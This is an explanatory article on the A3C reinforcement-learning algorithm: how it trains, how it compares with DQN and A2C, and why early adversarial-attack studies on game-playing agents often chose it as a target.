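# A3C as a test case for the robustness of reinforcement learning

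## What are policies, perturbations and robustness?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game, receives rewards that depend on what happens there, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) is an algorithm for training such agents. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues introduced it at Google DeepMind in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016). From 2017 on, researchers studying how trained agents fail under attack often tested A3C agents, usually alongside agents trained with DQN, an older algorithm. A3C was one of several common targets and is no longer the main one. How far these results apply to trained agents in general depends on what the researchers changed, how much they changed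 it, and what they counted as failure.

### How an agent learns to play Pong

In the Atari version of Pong, the agent moves one paddle and a built-in opponent moves the other. The agent receives a reward of +1 when the ball gets past the opponent, −1 when the agent misses the ball, and 0 otherwise. The state of the game is everything that determines what can happen next, such as the positions and speeds of the ball and paddles. The game emulator stores the state in its memory, but the agent receives only an observation, the picture on the screen.

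A single frame shows where the ball is but not where it is heading. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues therefore gave their network the last four frames at once in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), the paper that introduced DQN. They turned each frame grey, shrank it and cropped it to 84 × 84 pixels, which makes 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 input numbers. Many papers call this stack of frames "the state". This loose usage causes problems only when somebody tampers with the frames, which changes the observation but not the true state.

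At each step $t$ the agent picks an action $a_t$, such as moving the paddle up, and receives a reward $r_t$. Training aims at a high return, the sum of all rewards from that step on, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point that arrives 20 steps later counts for 0.82, and one that arrives 100 steps later counts for 0.37. Researchers often drop the discount when they evaluate a trained agent. For example, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), the first study of agents facing adversarial inputs after training, averaged the total reward over ten runs.

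The policy $\pi$ is the rule that turns an observation into an action, or into a probability for each action. In deep reinforcement learning, this rule is a neural network, and training changes its weights. The value function $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows its policy. The value is low, for example, when the ball is about to slip past the agent's paddle. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows the policy. The difference $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is the advantage of that action.

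DQN (deep Q-network) learns action values. Its network outputs one value per action, and training moves the value of the chosen action towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. The trained agent takes the action with the highest value. If "up" has a value of 0.51 and "down" has a value of 0.50, it moves up every time.

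Policy-gradient algorithms adjust the action probabilities directly. Suppose the network gives "up" a probability of 0.6, the agent moves up, and the return turns out better than expected. Training then changes the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)\, A(s,a),$$

where $A$ is the estimated advantage. A positive advantage makes the action more likely in similar situations and a negative one makes it less likely. One could use the raw return in place of $A$, but then a good shot early in a lost rally would count against itself, and only a great many games would average the error out. Subtracting an estimate of the value removes much of this noise. Algorithms that learn a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic) together are known as actor-critic methods, and A3C is one, with several workers updating the same network in parallel.

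The choice between the two families depends partly on the task. Plaat (2020) explains in the textbook *Learning to Play* that value-based methods suit tasks with a short list of possible actions and do less well where actions are continuous, like the movements of a robot arm. Policy-gradient methods handle continuous actions but can need many samples.

Besides A3C and DQN, two other algorithms are often attacked. TRPO (trust region policy optimization) is a policy-gradient method that limits how much the action probabilities can change, on average, in one update. PPO (proximal policy optimization) has the same aim but needs less computation. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed its objective to stop improving once an action's probability has moved by a set fraction, for example 20%, in the favoured direction.

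Most experiments use either Atari 2600 games or the physics simulator MuJoCo. In the Atari games, which also run in a simulator, the agent receives images as input and has at most 18 actions to choose from. In MuJoCo, the agent controls jointed bodies with continuous actions, often using physical measurements such as joint angles instead of images.

### Why tiny changes can add up

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network get it wrong. The idea comes from image classification. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed each pixel of a set of handwritten digits by at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. People can still read digits changed this way, but one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

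Their method, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM, starts from a simple case. Suppose that a model computes a score as a weighted sum of its inputs, $g(x) = w \cdot x$. An attacker adds a perturbation $\eta$, and the score becomes

$$g(x + \eta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta.$$

The attacker may change each input by at most $\varepsilon$. Changing input $i$ by $\eta_i$ changes the score by $w_i \eta_i$, which is largest when $\eta_i$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as the weight $w_i$. So the best perturbation is $\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. It raises the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, or $\varepsilon n m$ if there are $n$ inputs and the average absolute weight is $m$.

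Small changes to each input can add up to a large effect because the network has so many inputs. For the Pong network, $n = 28{,}224$, so a change of 0.001 to every input can shift a linear score by about 28 times the average absolute weight. A change of 0.001 is roughly a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image. Saving the image again in that format would erase the change, so the attacker has to alter the numbers on their way into the network rather than the screen.

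Random noise of the same size does far less harm because its contributions mostly cancel. If all weights had the same absolute size $m$, noise with random signs would typically shift the score by $0.001 \times \sqrt{28{,}224} \times m$, or $0.17m$, which is 1/168 of the shift the attacker achieves. Training on noise is also a poor defence. A network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on randomly perturbed digits still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial ones.

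Neural networks are not linear, but over a short enough distance one can treat them as if they were. FGSM takes the loss $J(\theta, x, y)$, which measures how far the network's output for input $x$ is from the correct answer $y$, and puts its gradient in the place of the weights:

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

A single backward pass through the network yields this gradient, so the attack is cheap.

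A policy's choice of action has no correct answer to compare it with, so Huang and colleagues assumed that the trained agent plays well and treated its preferred action as correct. Raising the loss then lowers the probability of that action. DQN outputs values, which they converted into probabilities only to compute the attack. This form of FGSM is designed to change the agent's action rather than to lower its return. In Pong, a wrong move while the ball is at the far end may not lower the return.

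*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that linearity is also why deep networks are so easy to fool, but this is less certain. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test in which the linearity assumption failed. An image and its FGSM version lay on different linear pieces of the network's function, and the function bent more along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The derivation still shows how to construct the attack and how small changes accumulate.

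### How much the attacker may change, and how hard they try

Letting each input change by at most $\varepsilon$ limits the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the perturbation, which is the size of its largest entry. Other norms allow other kinds of change. Huang and colleagues compared the $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ norms, and set the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ limits to the values those norms take when every input changes by exactly $\varepsilon$.

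| Limit | Quantity with a cap | Cap for the Pong input at ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | Largest change to any one input | 0.001 |
| $\ell_2$ | Square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.168 |
| $\ell_1$ | Sum of absolute changes | 28.2 |

Under the $\ell_1$ limit, the attacker can turn 28 inputs from black to white and leave the rest of the picture unchanged. In one Pong example, the best perturbation under this limit added a fake ball below the real one. Under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, $\varepsilon$ limits the total size of the perturbation rather than the change to each input. Every perturbation that satisfies the $\ell_\infty$ limit also satisfies the other two, but not the reverse. An $\ell_1$ attacker therefore has more options than an $\ell_\infty$ attacker at the same $\varepsilon$, which matters when comparing results across norms.

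FGSM takes one large step and trusts the linear approximation all the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is projection back into the allowed region. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit, projection resets any input that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value to the nearest permitted value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations but at very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they could not rule out rare perturbations with higher losses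 that such a search misses.

PGD has since become the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that FGSM is known to underestimate the worst case. Huang and colleagues chose FGSM for their earlier work on agents because it takes little compute, accepting that it would succeed less often. Their attacks can therefore show that a policy is vulnerable but not that it is robust, since a stronger attack may still work where FGSM fails.

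Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim's network weights and can use them to compute gradients, while in a black-box attack the attacker lacks the weights. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines black-box attacks more strictly, as those where the attacker knows little or nothing about the system beyond what queries reveal. It uses "gray-box" for attacks where the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. By that standard, some of the attacks on agents that researchers call black-box are gray-box.

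An attacker who lacks the victim network's weights can train a substitute on the same task, compute a perturbation on the substitute, and apply it to the victim. If the perturbation also works on the victim, it is said to transfer. Transfer can be more successful in one direction than in the other. Goodfellow and colleagues tested two digit classifiers, one trained normally and one trained on adversarial examples. Perturbations computed on the first caused a 19.6% error rate on the second, while those computed on the second caused a 40.9% error rate on the first. For agents, Huang and colleagues distinguished transfer between policies trained with the same algorithm from transfer between policies trained with different algorithms. In the second case, the attacker needs to know less about the victim.

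### Four things called robustness

Researchers use "robust" for at least four properties of agents and algorithms, and each A3C experiment discussed below tests only one of them.

Stable training is a property of the algorithm. In the A3C paper, Mnih and colleagues trained agents on five Atari games with 50 different learning rates and random initial weights. They called A3C "quite robust" because a wide range of learning rates gave good scores on each game. Schulman and colleagues also define "robust" as succeeding on a variety of problems without retuning. These experiments don't include attacks, and an algorithm that trains reliably can still produce policies that fail under a small perturbation.

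FGSM and PGD test a policy's resistance to altered observations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalize this kind of attack in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. An adversary replaces the true state $s$ with some $\nu(s)$ from a set of permitted alternatives, the agent chooses its action from $\pi(a \mid \nu(s))$, and the environment moves on from $s$. In Pong, for example, the attack changes the image the agent sees but not the ball's actual position. Unlike a classifier's mistake on a single image, an agent's wrong action changes the situations it meets next, so the usual measure of robustness is the share of its nominal return (its return without an adversary) that the agent keeps under attack.

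An agent may see everything correctly and still fail if the environment itself changes, for example if a robot's leg becomes heavier, a surface becomes more slippery, or the walls of a maze are in different places. Zhang and colleagues treat changes in physical quantities such as mass and length as a separate problem from their own, because these changes affect how the true state evolves. The environment can also change without an adversary, as when an agent meets a layout it was not trained on.

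An attacker can also tamper with an agent's training. NIST calls this poisoning, as opposed to evasion, which targets a finished model. An agent's training data are its own experiences, so a poisoner could alter the observations or rewards it learns from. The attacker may want to stop the agent from learning anything useful, or to plant a backdoor. An agent with a backdoor behaves normally until a pattern chosen by the attacker appears in its input.

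## How does A3C work?

A3C trains an agent on an Atari game by running many copies of the game at once. Each copy has its own worker, a thread that plays the game, computes how the network should change, and applies that change to weights shared by all workers. Mnih and colleagues ran 16 workers on one machine in most of their Atari experiments. Only one network remains after training, so an attacker targeting the finished agent doesn't have to deal with the separate workers.

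### One worker's loop

The shared weights are $\theta$ for the policy and $\theta_v$ for the value function. Each worker repeats five steps:

1. It copies the shared weights into its own network, as $\theta'$ and $\theta'_v$.
2. It plays up to $t_{max}$ steps with this copy, drawing each action at random according to the policy's probabilities. It stops early if the game ends.
3. It estimates the value of the state it has reached, or uses 0 if the game is over.
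4. It goes back through the steps from last to first, computes a return for each one, and adds up the gradients.
5. It applies the total to the shared weights and starts again.

On Atari, $t_{max}$ was 5 and the agent repeated each chosen action for four frames, so one pass through the loop covered 20 frames, or about a third of a second of play.

In step 5, the worker doesn't wait for the others or lock them out. Mnih and colleagues took this approach from Hogwild!, a 2011 method for training a model with several threads and no locks. If two workers write to the same weight at almost the same moment, one change can overwrite the other. Adding up the gradients of several steps before writing makes this rarer.

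### Returns, advantages and losses

Suppose that a worker playing Pong takes three steps with rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and that its network gives the state after the third step a value of 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the worker computes the returns backwards, each from the one after it:

$$R_3 = 1 + 0.99 \times 0.5 = 1.495$$
$$R_2 = 0 + 0.99 \times 1.495 \approx 1.480$$
$$R_1 = 0 + 0.99 \times 1.480 \approx 1.465$$

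If the network predicted a value of 1.2 for the first state, the first action has an estimated advantage of 1.465 − 1.2 = 0.265. Things went somewhat better than expected, so training makes that action more likely. The general formula is

$$A(s_t, a_t) = \big(r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1}\big) + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t).$$

The bracket contains the rewards the worker received over the next $k$ steps. The second term is the network's estimate of all rewards after that, and the third is its estimate of all rewards from the start of those steps. In the example, $k$ is 3 for the first action, 2 for the second and 1 for the third, because each return runs to the end of the segment.

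Looking several steps ahead speeds up learning. With $k = 1$ throughout, the point would at first affect only the action just before it, and would affect earlier actions only after the value estimates had improved. However, the estimate at the end of the segment can still be wrong. If the true value of the last state were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the first return would be too high by $0.99^3 \times 0.2$, or about 0.19, and correcting it would remove most of the advantage.

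The worker uses these numbers in two losses, which training tries to make small. For each step, the policy loss is

$$L_\pi = -\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t; \theta')\, A(s_t, a_t) - \beta H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t; \theta')\big).$$

The first term is the policy-gradient rule from the previous section, written as a loss. In a simplified Pong, the agent has probabilities of 0.6 for "up", 0.3 for "down" and 0.1 for "stay", and it moves up with an advantage of 0.265. The network computes a score for each action and then converts the scores into probabilities. The first term raises the score for "up" in proportion to $(1 - 0.6) \times 0.265 = 0.106$, and lowers the scores for "down" and "stay" in proportion to 0.080 and 0.027. For the same positive advantage, an unlikely action therefore gets a larger increase in its score than a likely one.

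The second term is the entropy bonus. The entropy $H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s)$ measures how evenly the policy spreads probability across actions. It is 0 if the agent is certain of its action and 1.79 if Pong's six actions are all equally likely. Mnih and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01 on Atari, so the bonus is at most about 0.018 in Pong. It keeps the agent from settling on one action before it has tried the others enough.

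The value loss is the squared error of the prediction:

$$L_V = \big(R_t - V(s_t; \theta'_v)\big)^2.$$

For the first state, the squared error is $0.265^2$, or 0.070, and reducing it moves the prediction from 1.2 towards 1.465. The next time the agent reaches a similar state, it will predict a higher return, so the same result will produce a smaller advantage.

The program must treat the advantage in the policy loss as a fixed number. Otherwise, since $-\log \pi$ is positive, training could lower the policy loss by raising $V$, whether or not the agent played any better. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists failing to fix the advantage among the common pitfalls. It also attributes many practical failures of actor-critic methods to details such as the relative weights of the losses, the length of the segments and the choice of optimizer. Two programs called A3C may differ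 in all of these details.

### Why parallel games can replace stored experience

Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, so a network that trained on them in order would make many similar updates in a row. During a long rally at the top of the screen, for example, it could lose what it had learned about the bottom.

DQN avoids this problem with experience replay, which stores past steps and trains the network on a random selection of them. In the version used in *Accelerated Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Stooke and Abbeel, 2018), the store held a million steps, and the network trained on each one eight times on average. Replay needs a lot of memory, and it supplies steps from older versions of the policy. DQN can learn from such steps because its target depends on the best next action, whichever policy collected the data. But the policy gradient is an average over the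 actions that the current policy takes, so old steps would distort it.

A3C gets varied training data by running many games at once. At any moment one worker may be serving, another may be about to miss the ball, and a third may be mid-rally, so their combined updates cover many situations. *Efficient Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clemente, Castejón and Chandra, 2017) compares this to a replay memory that contains only current experience. A3C trains on each step once and then discards it.

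Parallel games help only if they are at different points. Some of Stooke and Abbeel's policy-gradient runs failed very early because all the games began in similar states. Starting each game with a random number of random actions fixed the problem.

Mnih and colleagues also trained three value-based algorithms with parallel workers and no replay, and found that the workers stabilized those as well. They suggested that adding replay to their methods could still reduce how much an agent needs to play, which matters most when the simulation is slow.

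### Stale gradients

While one worker plays its five steps, the other 15 are finishing segments of their own. If all run at about the same speed, the shared weights change roughly 15 times between the moment a worker copies them and the moment it writes its own update. Its gradient was computed for weights that no longer exist, and is called stale. If $\tau_k$ is the number of updates in between, $g$ the gradient and $\eta$ the learning rate, the $k$-th update is

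$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\, g(\theta_{k - \tau_k}).$$

Staleness does little harm if the weights move only slightly in the meantime. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) made this precise in *Towards Understanding Asynchronous Advantage Actor-critic*. They proved that a simplified A3C converges if the delay stays below some limit, though in general only to a point where the gradient is close to zero, which may not be the best policy. They also proved that each of $N$ workers needs only about $1/N$ of the samples a single worker would need, assuming the samples are independent. Consecutive steps of a game are not independent, and for these they proved only convergence, although their experiments still showed a speed-up roughly proportional to the number of workers. Their simplified A3C uses a simpler value function than a deep network and lets only one worker write to the shared weights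 at a time.

Some later systems have a more harmful kind of delay. Babaeizadeh, Frosio and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning through Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic on a GPU*, moved the network to a graphics processor and put the workers' experience in a queue. By the time the program trains on a step, the network has changed, so one version of the policy chose the action and another computes the gradient. The gradient of $\log \pi$ contains the factor $1/\pi$. If the probability of the chosen action drops from 0.5 to 0.001 while the step is in the queue, this factor grows from 2 to 1,000. Babaeizadeh and colleagues added a small constant to the probabilities to limit this factor. In the original A3C, each worker uses the same copy of the network to choose its actions and compute its gradient, so only the update arrives late. An unlikely action can still produce a very large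 gradient, so A3C caps the gradient's size.

Researchers still study such delays, now often in training language models. In *Align and Filter*, Honari, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2026) distinguish two sources. Backward lag exists before an update starts, because an older policy collected the data. Forward lag builds up over several updates on the same data, as in PPO. A3C uses each segment for a single update, so it has only backward lag. How much lag a system tolerates depends on the set-up. In *Stale but Stable* (2026), a run with a lag of 1 held a benchmark score near 0.30, while an otherwise identical run with a lag of 8 peaked near 0.34 and then fell to about 0.14. Those lags count updates on large batches, so they are not comparable with A3C's 15 small updates.

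### Why shared statistics helped

A3C usually applies its gradients with RMSProp, a rule that adapts the step size for each weight. RMSProp keeps a running average $g$ of the squared gradient $\Delta\theta^2$ and divides each step by its square root:

$$g \leftarrow \alpha g + (1 - \alpha)\,\Delta\theta^2, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \frac{\Delta\theta}{\sqrt{g + \epsilon}}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero and is unrelated to the perturbation size. The larger a weight's gradients usually are, the smaller its steps are relative to them.

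The 16 workers can each keep their own average or all update a shared one. Mnih and colleagues compared both options, along with a simpler rule, gradient descent with momentum, on four Atari games. For each they did 50 runs with different learning rates and initial weights. Shared averages, which also use less memory, gave good scores over the widest range of settings, followed by separate averages and then momentum.

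The 2016 paper reports this result without explaining it, but the reason may be that a shared average is much more up to date than one kept by each worker. With $\alpha = 0.99$, the average mostly reflects the last 100 or so updates. A shared average covers the last 100 changes by all workers. A worker that counts only its own updates needs about 1,600 changes to the shared network to collect 100, and by then the oldest gradients describe a rather different network.

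### The 2016 results

Mnih and colleagues compared A3C with DQN and three improved versions of DQN on 57 Atari games. Double DQN corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate action values, dueling DQN estimates the state's value and the advantages separately, and prioritized DQN replays significant experiences more often. Because scoring differs greatly between games, they converted scores to a scale on which random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. Each test game began from a position in a human player's game.

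| Algorithm | Training | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 8 days, GPU | 121.9% | 47.5% |
| Double DQN | 8 days, GPU | 332.9% | 110.9% |
| Dueling double DQN | 8 days, GPU | 343.8% | 117.1% |
| Prioritized DQN | 8 days, GPU | 463.6% | 127.6% |
| A3C | 1 day, 16 CPU cores | 344.1% | 68.2% |
| A3C | 4 days, 16 CPU cores | 496.8% | 116.6% |
| A3C with memory | 4 days, 16 CPU cores | 623.0% | 112.6% |

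The version with memory has an extra layer of LSTM cells, which carry information from one step to the next. It had the highest mean by a wide margin, but prioritized DQN had the highest median. A few games in which an agent scores many times as much as a human can raise the mean a lot, while the median shows how the agent does on a typical game. A3C's results were uneven. After four days of training, the version without memory scored 682 in Breakout, against 304 for DQN, but only 0.1 in Freeway, where DQN scored 25.8. In Pong, a favourite game for later attacks, it won by 5.6 points on average, while DQN won by 16.2.

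The paper's main practical result was that A3C trained quickly on ordinary hardware, which later made it attractive to researchers who needed agents to attack. On seven games, two workers reached a fixed score 2.1 times as fast as one worker, eight workers 6.9 times as fast, and 16 workers 12.5 times as fast. A3C also learned to drive in a racing simulator, reaching roughly 75% to 90% of a human tester's score in about 12 hours.

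The paper's robustness test varied only the learning rate and the initial weights, and involved no adversary. Almost no run with a suitable learning rate ended with a score of zero.

A3C stopped being a leading method long ago. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Methods in Character Animation* (2022) describes A3C and its synchronous version, A2C, as "largely of historical value now".

### What an attacker meets

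The Atari network in most of these experiments is small, with about 680,000 weights for Pong's six actions. Like the 2013 DQN network, it has two convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters, followed by a layer of 256 units. That layer feeds two outputs.

The first output is the policy. The network computes a score $z_a$ for each action and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

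$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

An attacker who has the weights can compute how each pixel affects A3C's action probabilities and apply FGSM directly, without first converting action values into probabilities as DQN requires.

The second output is the value estimate. The agent doesn't use it to choose actions after training, so a perturbation that changes only this output doesn't affect play. An attacker can still use the value estimate, because it predicts the agent's future reward from each state. Both outputs depend on the same layers, so a perturbation aimed at one will often change the other.

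A trained A3C agent can either sample its actions from the policy's probabilities, as it did in training, or act greedily by always taking the most likely action. Suppose an attack lowers the probability of "up" from 0.6 to 0.5 and raises that of "down" from 0.3 to 0.4. A greedy agent still moves up every time, while a sampling agent moves up 50% of the time instead of 60%. Two agents with identical weights can therefore differ in how robust they appear.

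Some A3C agents have LSTM cells, which give them memory, so perturbing one frame can influence later actions even if the later frames are untouched. For continuous tasks in MuJoCo, the policy network outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and the agent samples its action from that distribution. Mnih and colleagues used separate policy and value networks for those tasks, so an attack on one network leaves the other unchanged.

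### A2C, and whether asynchrony matters

A2C (advantage actor-critic) has the same losses as A3C but makes the workers wait for one another. They all play a segment with the same weights, the program averages their gradients into one update, and they all continue with the new weights, so no gradient is stale. Wu, Mansimov and colleagues (2017) used this synchronous version as a baseline in *Scalable trust-region method for deep reinforcement learning using Kronecker-factored approximation*, and reported an average score of 19.9 in Pong, close to the maximum of 21.

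*High-Throughput Synchronous Deep RL* (Liu, Yeh and Schwing, 2020) lists practical advantages of synchronous training: it makes better use of graphics processors, which work best on large batches, and it is deterministic, so the same random seed gives the same agent. An A3C run depends on the order in which threads write, so repeating it with the same seed can produce different weights. This matters for attack research because another team can't recreate an A3C victim exactly without its published weights.

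A2C's drawback is that it has to wait for the slowest game. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) measured the effect on speed in *IMPALA*, using two tasks in DeepMind Lab, a 3D environment. On a simple task, A2C without a graphics processor handled 9,000 frames per second and A3C handled 6,500. On a task whose episodes vary in length and restart slowly, A2C handled 5,000 and A3C handled 9,000. In these tests, A2C waited after every step. A variant that waited only at the end of each segment was faster than A3C on both tasks.

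When A3C appeared, some researchers suspected that its asynchronous updates improved performance by adding noise, which might aid exploration or keep the network from overfitting. OpenAI found no evidence for this when it released A2C, a synchronous version of A3C, in 2017. A2C performed better than OpenAI's own asynchronous implementations, though the announcement gives no scores for that comparison.

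Other comparisons support this, with some caveats. Stooke and Abbeel trained synchronous and asynchronous agents on 49 Atari games. On a scale where 1 is human level, the asynchronous agents had a median score of 0.53, while the synchronous agents had medians of 0.65 with 16 parallel games and 0.48 with 128. Changing the number of parallel games therefore made more difference than dropping synchronization. However, each asynchronous learner was a small A2C agent with 16 parallel games, and the learners locked the weights while writing to them, so this was not quite the original 2016 A3C. Espeholt and colleagues found that A3C did worse than A2C on most of five DeepMind Lab tasks.

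Comparing published scores is less informative. The synchronous agent of Clemente and colleagues beat the 2016 A3C score in Pong by 20.6 to 5.6 but lost in Space Invaders by 1,077 to 15,731. The two teams started their test games differently, and Clemente and colleagues say the scores are not directly comparable.

All these experiments measured scores or speed, but agents with similar scores may have learned different things. Stooke and Abbeel showed this with a variant of DQN on the game Q\*bert. They adjusted the learning rates until agents trained with different batch sizes had nearly the same scores throughout training, but the sizes of the agents' weights still differed. Similarly, an A2C agent and an A3C agent could play equally well but respond differently to a perturbed image. None of the comparisons tested this, so there is good reason to keep attack results on the two algorithms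 separate.

Implementation details can matter as much as the choice between A3C and A2C. *A2C*, a documentation page for the reinforcement learning library Stable-Baselines3, suggests a different version of RMSProp if training is unstable or if users want to match the performance of the library's predecessor. An attack paper that gives only the algorithm's name therefore omits some of what determines how the victim agent behaves.

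## Why did robustness researchers choose A3C?

A3C was about a year old when the first papers on attacking trained agents came out in early 2017, and it had the highest mean Atari score in the comparison published in its original paper. Papers that explain the choice of A3C do so in a sentence or two. Other likely reasons, such as the small amount of compute needed to train it, have to be inferred from the circumstances.

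### What the authors wrote

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, called A3C "one of the most successful algorithms" for training deep policies and mentioned its efficient parallel implementation. They attacked only A3C agents playing Pong, using only FGSM, and cited lack of space as the reason. They did not argue that A3C could represent other algorithms.

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents with A3C and DQN on five Atari games and called both algorithms "state-of-the-art". They also said that A3C was known to perform better than DQN on Atari. The 2016 results support this overall, but not for Pong, one of the five games.

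A third explanation comes from research on path finding, in which a simulated robot has to cross a map from a starting point to a goal. In *Gradient Band-based Adversarial Training for Generalized Attack Immunity of A3C Path Finding*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2018) noted that other researchers had used Q-learning (the older method that DQN extends), DQN and A3C for this task. Chen's team chose A3C as "better and more general" because its parallel workers shorten training and make it more stable.

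These reasons all concern how well A3C learns. They don't show that A3C is representative, because an algorithm can learn well and still produce policies with unusual weaknesses. Success in training is still a sensible criterion for choosing an agent to attack, because an attack on a badly trained agent proves little when the agent might have lost anyway. Kos and Song, for example, attacked their agent only after it had reached the best possible reward over a number of games.

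Huang and colleagues instead attacked DQN, TRPO and A3C to find out whether the training algorithm affects how vulnerable a policy is. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attack and defense in reinforcement learning*, list this comparison as one of the two main contributions of Huang's paper. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π\*s*, point out that the comparison is informative because TRPO and A3C learn probabilities over actions, while a DQN policy is deterministic.

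Behzadan and Munir attacked DQN in 2017, in what their survey calls the first report of attacks on finished agents. *RoAd-RL* (2026), which presents a software library for robustness research, instead credits Huang and colleagues with the first systematic demonstration. Results on DQN alone would not have shown whether only value-based agents were vulnerable. Adding A3C and TRPO showed that policy-gradient agents were vulnerable too.

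### Reasons the authors did not give

A3C was probably more attractive because it could be trained quickly without a graphics processor. Kos and Song mention its efficiency, as do Chen and colleagues, but neither paper mentions that it runs on ordinary processors. The experiments by Lin and colleagues required at least ten trained agents, one for each combination of game and algorithm. At the speeds reported in 2016, five DQN agents would take 40 days on one graphics processor, while five A3C agents would take five days on one 16-core machine. Lin and colleagues don't report their training times, so these figures only illustrate how much time a small team could save.

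Ready-made code may also have led researchers to choose A3C, though the evidence is thin. Kos and Song write that they used "a TensorFlow implementation" of A3C (TensorFlow is Google's machine-learning library), but they don't say who wrote it or whether its availability influenced their choice.

A3C also suits attacks designed for image classifiers, such as FGSM, because it outputs action probabilities. A DQN agent always chooses the highest-valued action, which amounts to giving that action a probability of 1. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change which action has the highest value, so the loss stays the same and the gradient that FGSM needs is zero.

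This problem still comes up. *Actor Critic with Experience Replay-based automatic treatment planning for prostate cancer* (2025) compares FGSM attacks on two agents that plan radiotherapy. One uses DQN and the other uses ACER, an actor-critic algorithm that, unlike A3C, stores and reuses past steps. For the DQN agent, the gradient was almost zero in every state.

Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by converting DQN's action values into probabilities. Lin and colleagues did the same with a softmax function that includes a temperature $T$:

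$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/T}}.$$

The attacker has to choose $T$, which controls how strongly a difference in value affects the probabilities. Suppose a DQN agent has two actions with values of 0.51 and 0.50. With $T = 1$ the probabilities are 50.2% and 49.8%, so the agent seems almost indifferent. With $T = 0.01$ they are 73% and 27%, although the agent behaves the same way in both cases. Lin and colleagues set $T$ to 1 when they used this formula to decide when to attack DQN agents. For A3C agents they could use the policy's own probabilities.

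A3C also gives the attacker a value estimate. Kos and Song used it to choose which frames to perturb, and Chen and colleagues used it to decide where to place obstacles on a map. Neither team gives this as a reason for choosing A3C, and a DQN's highest action value could serve a similar purpose.

None of these conveniences can have been decisive for the field as a whole. TRPO also outputs action probabilities, yet few early papers attacked it, and DQN was a popular target despite the extra step.

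### Was A3C the standard target?

The survey by Behzadan and Munir includes a table of nine attack papers published up to 2018. Their descriptions of these papers allow a count of the victims:

| Algorithms attacked | Papers |
|---|---|
| DQN or double DQN, but not A3C | 3 |
| A3C and either DQN or double DQN | 3 |
| A3C, but neither DQN nor double DQN | 1 |
| Q-learning, or an algorithm the survey does not name | 2 |

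Of the nine papers, at least six used DQN or double DQN, and four used A3C. Only Kos and Song attacked A3C without also attacking some form of DQN. The sample is small, and Behzadan and Munir warn that their survey may have missed some recent work.

The 2019 survey by Chen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Of the eight attacks it lists, two target DQN, one A3C, one Q-learning and one a planning network called VIN. The other three, the FGSM attack by Huang and colleagues and two attacks by Lin and colleagues, target no single algorithm and were all tested on both DQN and A3C. Including them brings the totals to five for DQN and four for A3C. This is only weak confirmation, because the two surveys cover several of the same papers and half of the eight attacks concern path planning, Chen and colleagues' own field.

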